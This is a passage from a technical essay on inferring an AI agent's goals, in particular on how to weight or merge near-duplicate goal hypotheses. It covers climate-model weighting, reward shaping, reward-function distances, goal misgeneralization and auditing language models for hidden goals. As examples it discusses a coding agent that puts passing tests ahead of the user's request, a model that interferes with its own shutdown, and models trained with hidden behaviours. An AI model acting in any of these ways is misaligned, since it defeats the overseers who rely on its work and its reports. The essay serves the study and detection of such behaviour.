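Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The numerator has the role of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the denominator is the discount. The constant σ_S is the similarity scale. Two models σ_S apart have a similarity of 0.37, and the similarity falls quickly at greater distances.

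Knutti and colleagues used the scheme to project Arctic sea ice in September. In a moderate-emissions scenario, the weighted models projected almost no September ice by 2100, with a range of 0 to about 4 million square kilometers. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion, because some models have almost no September ice today and others have more in 2100 than the real Arctic has now. Most of the improvement must have come from the numerator, since changing the strength of the similarity discount hardly affected the results.

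They chose σ_D by treating each model in turn as the truth and checking whether the weighted range from the other models was wide enough to contain it. They set σ_S at 0.5 and acknowledged that there is no objective way to find the best value for either constant.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) later chose σ_S on a firmer basis in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*. Institutes often run the same model several times from slightly different starting conditions. These runs differ only because weather is chaotic, so the distance between them shows how far apart two copies of one model can be. They used these distances to set σ_S at 0.54. They also point out that the discount disappears, leaving equal weights, if σ_S is so small that every model counts as unique or so large that every model counts as a copy of every other.

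Brunner and colleagues tested the discount by adding one run of a model to the list as if it were a new model. The original's weight fell by almost half for MIROC6, which has no close relatives, but by only about 20% for MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which has several. Adding the MPI-ESM1-2-HR run also lowered the weights of some other models. Most of these share components with it, but one has no obvious connection to it.

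The formula explains the difference. An exact copy raises the denominator of an isolated model from 1 to 2, which halves its weight. If a model's similarities to its relatives already add up to 3, the copy raises its denominator from 4 to 5, which lowers its weight by only a fifth. Before rescaling, the model and its copy then have a combined weight of 2/5, compared with 1/4 for the model alone. Copying a model that has relatives therefore moves some weight from them to the duplicated model. Knutti and colleagues say that adding an identical model doesn't change the result, but this is exactly true only for a model without relatives.

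Under a scenario of very high emissions, the complete scheme lowered the models' average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C, mainly because several models with high future warming matched past observations poorly. In a test that used 27 older models as stand-ins for the real climate, the weights improved the median accuracy of the projections by 12% to 22%, though about 15% of cases got worse. Brunner and colleagues tested the performance weights with and without the similarity discount, but not the discount alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting for duplicates.

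Some climate scientists instead give more weight to models that agree with the others, because they take agreement as a sign of robustness. That makes sense if the models reached the same answer independently, but models that share code can agree whether or not the code is right. Likewise, one language model can write nine similar goals whether or not those goals are right.

The field hasn't settled on a method. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group as these two studies, describes a way of selecting models instead of weighting them. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), equal weighting persists despite growing evidence against it. Weights that account for performance and dependence have shown promise for specific uses, but there is still no consensus on how present-day observations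 should constrain projections in general.

### Why near-clones can't have everything

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, approach the problem from the other end, by asking what conditions a good set of weights should meet. Their main concern is AI benchmarks that average a model's scores on many tasks, some of which are almost the same, but the conditions apply to any list whose entries have distances between them:

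- **Positivity:** every entry gets some weight.
- **Symmetry:** entries in interchangeable positions get equal weights, so if all the entries are equally far apart, the weights are all equal.
- **Clone fairness:** entries that are very close together get nearly equal weights.
- **Continuity:** moving the entries slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- **Class continuity:** if a cluster of near-clones replaces one entry, the cluster's total weight is close to what the single entry had.

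Class continuity precisely defines what a fixed family share is meant to achieve. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that no weighting rule can satisfy class continuity, symmetry and clone fairness all at once.

To see why, take "do what the user asked" and three test variants that lie close together, far from the user goal. As the variants move closer and closer to each other, the list approaches one with only two entries, and symmetry gives each of those 1/2. By class continuity, the three variants must therefore share about 1/2. But how they share it depends on their arrangement:

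1. If the three are equally far from each other, symmetry gives each of them 1/6.
2. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, class continuity treats those two as a single entry. The pair and the third variant then get 1/4 each, and each member of the pair gets 1/8.

When all three variants are almost identical, the two arrangements are almost the same list, yet the third variant gets a weight of 1/6 in the first and 1/4 in the second. In the second arrangement, it also gets twice as much weight as each of its near-clones, which violates clone fairness.

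The first arrangement corresponds to a two-level prior, and the second to a prior with a third level for the close pair. So distances alone don't determine how many levels a family should have.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness but replace class continuity with locality, which requires that adding a clone change only the weights of entries near it. Without clone fairness, someone who can add entries to the list could place near-clones so that they take almost all of the original's weight.

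The simple similarity discount doesn't quite satisfy locality. Suppose goals A and B have a similarity of 0.5, and C is unlike both. Their weights are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. Adding an exact copy of A raises A's combined weight to 0.35 and lowers B's to 0.22. C's weight also rises, from 0.429 to 0.435, although C has nothing in common with the new entry. This change is small enough for most observers to ignore.

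### Sharing the volume of overlapping balls

Their own method satisfies all the conditions they keep. It treats each hypothesis as a point in space and draws a ball of radius r around it. Where balls overlap, it divides the volume of the overlap equally among them. A hypothesis's weight is its share of the total volume the balls cover.

On a line, a ball is an interval. With r = 1 and hypotheses at positions 0, 0.1 and 3, the first two get weights of 0.256 each and the third gets 0.488, close to the 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 they would get if the first two were exact copies. With r = 0.05, no balls overlap and each hypothesis gets a third. With r = 10, the balls mostly overlap and the weights are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37. The radius behaves like the similarity scale in the climate formula, since very small and very large values both move the weights toward equality. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also allow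 averaging over many radii, which avoids relying on a single one but requires choosing how to weight them.

Calculating the exact weights is slow because n balls can form up to 2ⁿ separate regions, or about a million for 20 hypotheses. A simulation can estimate the weights instead by drawing random points inside each ball and counting how many hypotheses lie within r of each point. The paper's formula requires about 2.9 million points per hypothesis for 95% confidence that all the weights for ten hypotheses are within 0.01 of the true values. A computer can do this quickly, but the number of points grows roughly with the square of the number of hypotheses. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

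The proof covers only straight-line distance. Adding up the differences along each coordinate, a common alternative, breaks the symmetry condition. An observer of an agent could use straight-line distance by describing each goal as a list of numbers, such as the probability of one particular action under that goal in each of 100 tasks.

However, if the observer adds tasks and keeps the same radius, near-copies may start to count as separate hypotheses. On a line, two balls whose centers are half a radius apart share 75% of their volume, but in 100 dimensions they share only about 1%.

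### Weighting answers by the space around them

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply a related idea to training language models on human preferences. In this training, people choose between pairs of answers, and an algorithm fits a reward function that gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. The standard algorithm ranks answers by how often they win, on average, against all the answers in the data, so adding near-copies of one answer changes how the others rank.

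Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. George's tessellation prior uses the same kind of region. Procaccia and colleagues then count each comparison in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. They prove that a new answer changes the fitted rewards very little if it is close enough to an existing one and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

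They tested the method with the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played the people who compared them. There were three types of people:

| | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really likes | Romance | Food | Art |
| Mildly interested in | Art | Romance | Food |
| Very uninterested in | Food | Art | Romance |

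The two datasets each had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions. The first covered the three topics, and the second added restaurants, which is nearly a clone of food. With the standard algorithm, romance got the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted algorithm, the average rewards were about the same in both datasets, and romance got the highest in each. These results are averages over 20 training runs.

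The winner changed because adding a near-copy of food counts each topic's result against food twice. If everyone always picks the topic they like better, romance beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. Counting a topic's matches against itself as 50%, the average win rates are 0.53 for romance, 0.50 for art and 0.47 for food. If restaurants are added as a second copy of food and nobody's preferences change, romance drops to 0.50 because it usually loses to food, and art rises to 0.55 because it usually beats food.

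Procaccia and colleagues designed these preferences to show the effect, and they don't claim to know how common such cases are in real data. Each answer appeared in only one comparison, whereas their proof assumes many. The experiment still shows that extra copies of one option can change which of two other options ranks higher. This can't happen with equal priors on goal hypotheses, because adding a variant leaves the odds between any two other hypotheses unchanged.

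The weights can be split very unevenly between near-copies, a flaw that matters more for goals than for preference data. In an example from the paper, the possible answers fill a unit square, and the data contain three of its corners. The top-right corner has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy 0.1 to its left reduces the corner's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight, 0.42, is still fairly close to the original 0.375.

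Moving the copy closer makes the split more uneven. At a distance of 0.01, the corner's weight is only 0.0025. But if the copy is exactly on the corner, each gets 0.1875. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to this jump, and to the method's dependence on how one defines the space of possible answers. The uneven split would hardly affect an observer who averages predictions over near-identical goals, but an observer who drops goals with low weights could lose the original wording and keep a slightly altered copy.

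### Choosing a distance and a scale for goals

The similarity discount is the easiest of these methods to use for goal hypotheses, because it needs only a distance between each pair. But the observer has to choose the distance measure and the scale, and those choices can matter as much as the choice of boundaries between families.

Suppose the nine test variants in the coding-agent example are 0.2 apart and each is a distance of 1 from "do what the user asked". The table applies the climate formula's discount with different similarity scales. As before, the record is three times as likely under the rival. The last column is for a task where the tests contradict the instructions.

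| Similarity scale | Prior of the rival | Posterior of the rival | Predicted chance of satisfying the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The rival's prior peaks at about 0.44, short of one half, because at any scale the variants are either not quite identical or slightly similar to the rival. The best scales lie between the distance within the family and the distance to the rival. These distances are far apart here, so any scale from 0.3 to 0.6 gives the rival a prior of about 0.4. If the goals formed a chain, each one close to the next, there would be no such gap, and the number of goals counted as distinct would depend on the scale.

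The repeat runs in Brunner and colleagues' study suggest a way to set the scale. An observer who uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, as Gelpí and colleagues do, could repeat the estimates for the same goal and measure how much they vary. Two goals whose estimates differ no more than this should count as copies. This gives a lower limit for the scale, but it doesn't show how different two goals must be before they should get separate weights.

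As with the spinner, the choice of tasks matters. If the tests and the instructions agree in every task, all distances are 0 and the discount gives equal priors. Measuring distance between the reward functions themselves, or between the wordings, would avoid choosing tasks but would require other choices.

The agent's own record is a poor source of tasks for measuring the distance between goals. Knutti and colleagues worry that two independent climate models will look more alike as both become more accurate, so the discount could penalize them for their accuracy. They found little sign of this problem in their sea-ice data, where duplicate models were much closer to each other than to the observations. The danger is greater with goals, because very different goals can fit the same record equally well. If the observer measures distance on that record, "pass the tests" and "do what the user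 asked" may look like copies just because both explain it. Imagined tasks in which the goals would lead to different behavior are better.

Two similar goals deserve separate weights if training could have produced them separately, but even well-chosen tasks can't show whether it could have. If an observer has reason to think it could, they can multiply each hypothesis's discounted weight by a factor for how likely training was to produce that goal.

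## Deciding when two reward functions express the same goal

A similarity discount lowers the weight of hypotheses that lie close together. Some hypotheses predict the same behavior in every situation, so an observer can merge them into one entry. When the goals are reward functions, exact tests can identify many of these duplicates.

After merging duplicate hypotheses, the observer also has to reset the merged entry's prior to what a single hypothesis should have. If nine copies each have a prior of 0.10 and the merged entry keeps their total of 0.90, the inflation from the duplicates remains.

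### Rescaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number can't change which course of action is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a less obvious change, potential shaping, is equally harmless. It starts from a potential Φ, which is a number for every state the agent can be in, and adjusts the reward for each step:

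new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. A reward that comes one step later is worth γ times as much.

Suppose an agent walks from A to B and then to G, where the episode ends. It gets 10 for reaching G and nothing for the first step, and γ is 0.9. The potential is 5 at B and 0 at A and G.

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
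| Step from B to G | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Return from A | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

With shaping, the agent gains 0.9 × 5 on entering B and loses 5 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so the discount reduces it to 0.9 × 5 and the two cancel. The same happens at every state along any route. Only the starting state's potential remains. All routes from that state share it, so it can't affect which route is best.

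Equivalent reward functions can look unrelated. Suppose the agent can also step back from B to A for no reward, and each state's potential is the best return available from it: 9 at A, 10 at B and 0 at G. The shaped reward is then 0 for both steps toward G and −1.9 for the step back. "Gain 10 for reaching G" and "lose 1.9 for every step back" are therefore the same goal, but a list of hypotheses could easily contain both.

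The potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Adding 2 to every reward breaks this condition because it is equivalent to a potential of −20 in every state, including G. The agent could then walk back and forth between A and B forever for a return of 20, compared with 12.8 for going straight to G.

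Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best behavior in at least some environments. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a set of candidates includes every reward function within some distance of a given one, it contains infinitely many shaped copies of that function. An observer who generates hypotheses by changing the rewards slightly may therefore just be adding copies.

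If the environment is known, more changes to a reward function become harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one called S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 6 have the same effect as rewards of 10 and 0. But if the environment changes so that X happens 90% of the time, the averages become 4.2 and 9, and the two goals may lead to different behavior.

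### What a noisy agent reveals

An agent that always takes the best action behaves the same after shaping or rescaling. The noisily rational agent, which chooses actions in proportion to exp(β × Q), behaves the same after shaping but not after rescaling. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s. This divides every exp(β × Q) by the same number, which cancels in the probabilities. Doubling the rewards doubles the gaps between action values, which has the same effect as doubling β. The table shows the agent at B, where it can move to G or back to A.

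| Reward function | Value of going to G | Value of going back | Probability of G (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8.1 | 0.87 |
| Shaped, with a potential of 5 at B | 5 | 3.1 | 0.87 |
| Doubled | 20 | 16.2 | 0.98 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a known environment, two reward functions give a noisily rational agent the same action probabilities only if they differ by shaping and redistribution.

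Whether the doubled reward is a duplicate therefore depends on how the observer treats β. If β is fixed, the original and doubled rewards are different hypotheses, which the observer can tell apart using data. If the observer fits β separately for each goal, they are exact duplicates, since halving β undoes the doubling. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travelers' preferences, makes the same point about rescaling. If the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the doubled reward acts like the original with a β of 2 or 4, so the two hypotheses overlap but are not identical.

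Which reward functions count as duplicates depends on the model of behavior. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents whose preference between two future rewards can reverse as time passes. Some of these agents plan around the reversal and others don't foresee it, and each type has its own version of reward shaping that leaves its behavior unchanged.

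Even ordinary shaping can change how an agent behaves while it is still learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping affects a learner exactly as if its initial value estimates were the potentials. In the example, an agent that starts with no information would learn as if it already believed that B was worth 5. The original and shaped rewards are therefore separate hypotheses about an agent in training, even though they are the same hypothesis about a fully trained one.

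The agent's choices also limit what a record of its behavior can reveal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that rewards consistent with an expert's behavior can take any values in states that the expert never visits. For a model closely related to the noisily rational agent, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes each action always fits as a reward function. This function rewards the agent for acting as it already does, and no amount of observation in the same environment can rule it out.

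### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Most pairs of goals fall between duplicate and unrelated. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) introduced a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes shaping and scale before comparing two reward functions.

EPIC first converts all shaped copies of a reward function to one canonical form. Let m(s) be the average reward for a random step out of state s, where the step can lead to any state, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. Then

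canonical reward = reward + γ × m(next state) − m(current state) − γ × M

Shaping lowers m(s) by Φ(s), up to a constant, so the terms containing m cancel the shaping. In the example, with the three states equally likely, the original and shaped rewards both give −2.33 for the step from A to B and 4.67 for the step from B to G. The calculation requires a reward even for the impossible jump from A to G, which the example sets to 10.

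The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen mix of steps, called the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for goals that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated goals and 1 for opposite ones.

A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose, by the standard of one reward function, if it acts optimally for the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

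16 × K × (size of the rewards) / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

where K grows if the agents often take steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. The limit is loose. With 10 states, two actions, a γ of 0.9 and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 200. A distance of 0.01 then permits a larger loss than any agent could suffer in that environment.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees for a particular environment. One version uses the canonical form

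canonical reward of an action = average over next states of [reward − V(current state) + γ × V(next state)]

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.) The average covers only next states that can occur, so it removes redistribution as well as shaping. If the agent in the example moves at random, going from B to G gets 1.60, going back gets −1.60, and the step from A to B gets 0. The shaped rewards give the same three numbers. The method then divides by the overall size of the canonical rewards, which removes scale, and measures the distance between the results.

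A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, as a share of the difference between the best and worst returns. EPIC gives no such bounds, partly because it counts rewards for impossible steps. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

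But distances estimated from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward function and its own shaped copy as 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate was 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The estimates are in the right order, which was enough for their purpose, but an observer who merged goals less than 0.1 apart would have kept the shaped copy as a separate hypothesis.

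Both distances can also merge goal hypotheses that make different predictions, because they ignore scale. An observer with a fixed β would merge the original and doubled rewards, even though these give probabilities of 0.87 and 0.98. That observer should leave out the step that removes scale.

Gleave and colleagues suggest using EPIC to cluster reward functions learned by different methods. They expect larger clusters to be more likely to be correct, because several methods reached a similar result. This is true only to the extent that the methods are independent. Lack of independence was also the problem with climate models that share code.

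Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, found that missing transitions distort EPIC's averages, so part of the shaping remains. On a grid of 100 squares, for example, there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one square to another, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo et al. propose SRRD, a distance that adds further averages to compensate. When they used it to identify agents from reward functions inferred from their behavior, it rated rewards from the same agent as more alike than EPIC did. They avoided STARC because computing V can take about as much work as training an agent.

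### Grouping goals by predicted behavior

An observer can also compare the behavior that two goals predict in a chosen set of situations, instead of comparing their reward functions. Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given input-output examples, uses a similar test. Two programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same output for every example input. When the search finds a program equivalent to one it already has, it discards the new one.

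This saves a lot of work. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes a small language in which several thousand expressions have only a few dozen distinct behaviors. The search still finds every solution that matters for the examples because, as *EcoSearch* (2024) explains, replacing part of a program with an equivalent part doesn't change the program's output on the examples.

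That guarantee covers only the examples. "Double the number" and "square the number" agree on 0 and 2, so a search with only those inputs keeps whichever it finds first, and someone who wants squares could get a doubling program. *The SemGuS Toolkit* (2024) describes a related problem in languages whose variables change while a program runs. Part of a program can then receive values outside the example inputs, so it isn't safe to discard that part just because its outputs match another part's on the examples.

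Many program synthesizers recover from a wrong answer by finding an input on which the program fails, adding it to the examples and searching again. An observer inferring an agent's goal can recover in the same way only if it has kept the hypotheses that looked like duplicates.

Goals rarely predict exactly the same probabilities, so the observer also needs a tolerance. Suppose one goal gives an action a probability of 0.90 in every task and another gives it 0.88. If the first is true, each task provides about 0.002 nats of evidence for it. The total is about 0.2 nats after 100 tasks and 2 nats after 1,000, so the two goals are practically duplicates in a short record but not in a long one.

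### When the coin moves

Grouping goals by behavior is dangerous if the chosen situations exclude those where the goals conflict. In CoinRun, the video game used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behavior in every training level because the coin was always at the right-hand end. An observer who merged them would probably have kept "get the coin", because the developers rewarded it, and deleted "go right", which better predicted what the agent did once the coin moved.

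Even when the coin is moved, an agent may get it without pursuing it, because the coin is often in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent still got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%.

Suppose the observer had kept a weight of 0.5 on each goal, and expected the agent to get a moved coin with probability 0.9 under "get the coin" and 0.555 under "go right". Each miss then favors "go right" by a Bayes factor of 4.45, and three misses raise its weight to 0.99. An observer who had deleted "go right" would still predict that the agent gets the coin in the next level with probability 0.9.

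The same agent had another near-duplicate goal, "go to the wall", because each level ended at a wall. To separate this goal from "go right", the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent's behavior and its reward estimates supported different goals.

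*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* borrows a distinction from Amin and Singh between two kinds of indistinguishable reward functions. Some represent the same preferences, such as a reward function and that function multiplied by two, and these are safe to merge. Others are unsafe to merge because they are indistinguishable only until the observer sees a situation in which they lead to different behavior. More varied experience can separate the second kind but not the first. In CoinRun, for example, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in new places.

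It is hard to guess in advance which of two such goals an agent has learned. In another experiment from the same paper, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color in agents trained with the same algorithm on similar mazes.

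Brown and Young tested 298 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 colored shapes. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though most of these pairs never occurred in training. In a subset of the agents, a single score for each object correctly predicted, for 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, which object an agent would reach more often. Goals from early in training also persisted after the developers trained the agent to pursue something else. Two agents could therefore both pursue the latest goal successfully but choose differently elsewhere because of their earlier training.

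Language models raise the same problem. Arghal and colleagues studied an agent in a grid world where a key opened a door on the way to the goal. The agent always collected the key and reached the goal, which fits both an agent that wants only to reach the goal and one that also wants the key for its own sake. Only the version without a door could separate the two explanations. In that version, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behavior.

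*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict what a human engineer would say instead of what is true. The two goals lead to the same answers on all the training code but different answers on code designed to fool the engineer.

### A rule for merging

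Suppose two hypotheses have priors p₁ and p₂, give the record likelihoods L₁ and L₂, and give some future action probabilities P₁ and P₂. Before rescaling, their contribution to the averaged prediction is

p₁ × L₁ × P₁ + p₂ × L₂ × P₂

Two hypotheses with priors p, likelihoods L and predictions P together contribute p₁ × L₁ × P₁ + p₂ × L₂ × P₂. If L₁ = L₂ and P₁ = P₂, this becomes (p₁ + p₂) × L₁ × P₁, the contribution of a single hypothesis with their combined prior, so one entry can replace the two without changing the overall prediction. In CoinRun, the likelihoods were equal throughout training, but the predictions for a moved coin differed.

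Under the more general condition in Skalse and colleagues' 2022 paper, data are sufficient for a given use of a reward function if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer for that use. The observer may therefore merge two goals only for particular situations and decisions, and only if the goals agree on the record, on any future evidence, and on every prediction that could affect a decision.

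Because the rule mentions decisions, it sometimes allows more merging than a strict comparison of behavior would. A supervisor might let the coding agent work alone only if the chance that it puts the tests first is below 0.1. That supervisor doesn't need separate predictions of 0.85 and 0.90, but does need to distinguish "every test in the folder passes" from "the test command finishes without an error" if the agent will be able to skip tests. If a later decision depends on a finer difference, the observer has to go back to the full list.

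### Choosing situations for an unknown deployment

The observer usually doesn't know what situations the agent will face, but can search for ones in which two goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing if every best policy for "go to the corner" is also a best policy for "go to the cheese". They measure conflict by regret, the gap between the best possible return under one goal and the return the agent gets under that goal. The observer could look for the situation in which an agent pursuing one goal has the most regret under the other, and merge the goals only if that regret is small.

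The search has to run in both directions. An agent that wants both passing tests and short code may always satisfy "pass the tests", but an agent that wants only passing tests may write long code.

The largest regret is a better guide than the average. If two goals agree completely in 99 situations and disagree completely in one, their average difference is only 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly prove that if the two goals conflict in no more than 5% of training levels, an agent can ignore the cheese and still come within 5% of the best average return. They also prove that training against the worst-case levels prevents this if the training is close enough to optimal. In their experiments, methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents that went to the corner.

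A search can only cover situations that the observer can construct, so failing to find a conflict doesn't prove that none exists. People can suggest situations to test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) considers a language model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. The model may care less about preserving itself, or the difference may apply only to shutdowns. To tell these explanations apart, an observer should also test threats that don't look like a shutdown, and compare the model's behavior with and without a threat.

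If the comparison still omits an important situation, the observer can detect it later by keeping the individual goals. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a range of possible reward functions for a language model trained to be less toxic, and used disagreement among these functions to flag prompts unlike the ones already studied. An observer could check each new situation in the same way and split a group of apparently equivalent goals when its members disagree.

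The goals can stay separate without causing duplicate inflation if they split one family's prior. "Get the coin" and "go right" could each get half of a single share, which would correct for their similarity in training without deleting either. The only benefit of a full merge is saving computation, so the observer can reserve it for provably equivalent goals, such as shaped copies of one reward function, and for lists too long to calculate any other way.

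## Merging goal hypotheses written in words

A person or a language model has to read two goals written in words, such as "get every test to pass" and "make the test suite succeed", and judge whether they are the same. This can't be proved with algebra, as it can when one reward function is a shaped copy of another. Lists of goals written in words also grow quickly, and many of the new entries repeat earlier ones.

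### How the list fills up

Asking the same model the same question many times can produce mostly duplicates. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each topic. The researchers converted each idea to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Only 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and new ones became rarer as the model wrote more.

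The real number of distinct ideas was probably higher. Each new idea had to differ from every earlier one, so accidental matches became more likely as the list grew. If two unrelated ideas have a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.8, and the comparisons are independent, a new idea will match at least one of 2,000 earlier ideas 86% of the time.

Newer models also repeat themselves, though researchers disagree about how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so an observer can't count on a second model to supply different goals.

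Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that embedding models rate any two answers to the same request as similar. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Repetition also appeared in a count that used no embeddings, where 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models compared it to a river.

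Rewording the request helped only partly. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected metaphors on twelve topics, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 0.48 to about 0.35, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount. An observer who asks a model for unusual goals may likewise get a more even list with few new goals.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) describes a system that infers what a user wants from conversation and limits the growth of its list of possible goals. The list always includes an "unspecified" goal, under which a language model plays a person with nothing particular in mind. The system prompts the model for more goals only when the unspecified goal best explains the user's words, and it includes the current list in the prompt. This should prevent exact repeats, but a model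 that has run out of new goals can still add a detail to an old one, such as "pass the tests to impress the reviewer".

Separate investigations also produce duplicates, because each runs without access to the others' hypotheses. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that compares two versions of a language model and describes how they differ. To test it, they prompted one version to adopt each of 36 personas in turn. For each persona, the system examined 35 groups of prompts about other traits and wrote one hypothesis per group. Nearly all the hypotheses passed a statistical test on new responses, and 65% of the groups yielded one that identified the persona. The list for a typical persona therefore contained about 23 versions of the correct explanation.

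Pooling reports from several auditors has the same effect. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have one hidden behavior each and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to 10 predictions about the hidden behavior each time, so pooling the runs for one model and one set of tools would give up to 160 predictions. Four of the models had a hidden behavior concerning animal welfare, which the agent identified in 60 of 64 runs using only ordinary chat. Pooling the 16 chat runs for one of these models would therefore give at least 15 versions of that prediction on average.

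Pooling hypotheses can be worthwhile despite the duplicates. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that uncovered a model's hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. However, if four investigators each succeed independently 13% of the time, at least one will succeed 43% of the time. With more than four, the combining step must sometimes have lost a correct finding. It may have favored a wrong goal that several investigators reported over the correct goal that only one found.

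### Surface form competition

A goal with many wordings gains weight when the observer counts each wording separately, but it can lose weight when the observer asks a language model for the probability of only one wording.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option is "whirlpool bath", and another is "puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is correct but not an option. This can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". Any method that ignores this competition between wordings favors answers that have few paraphrases.

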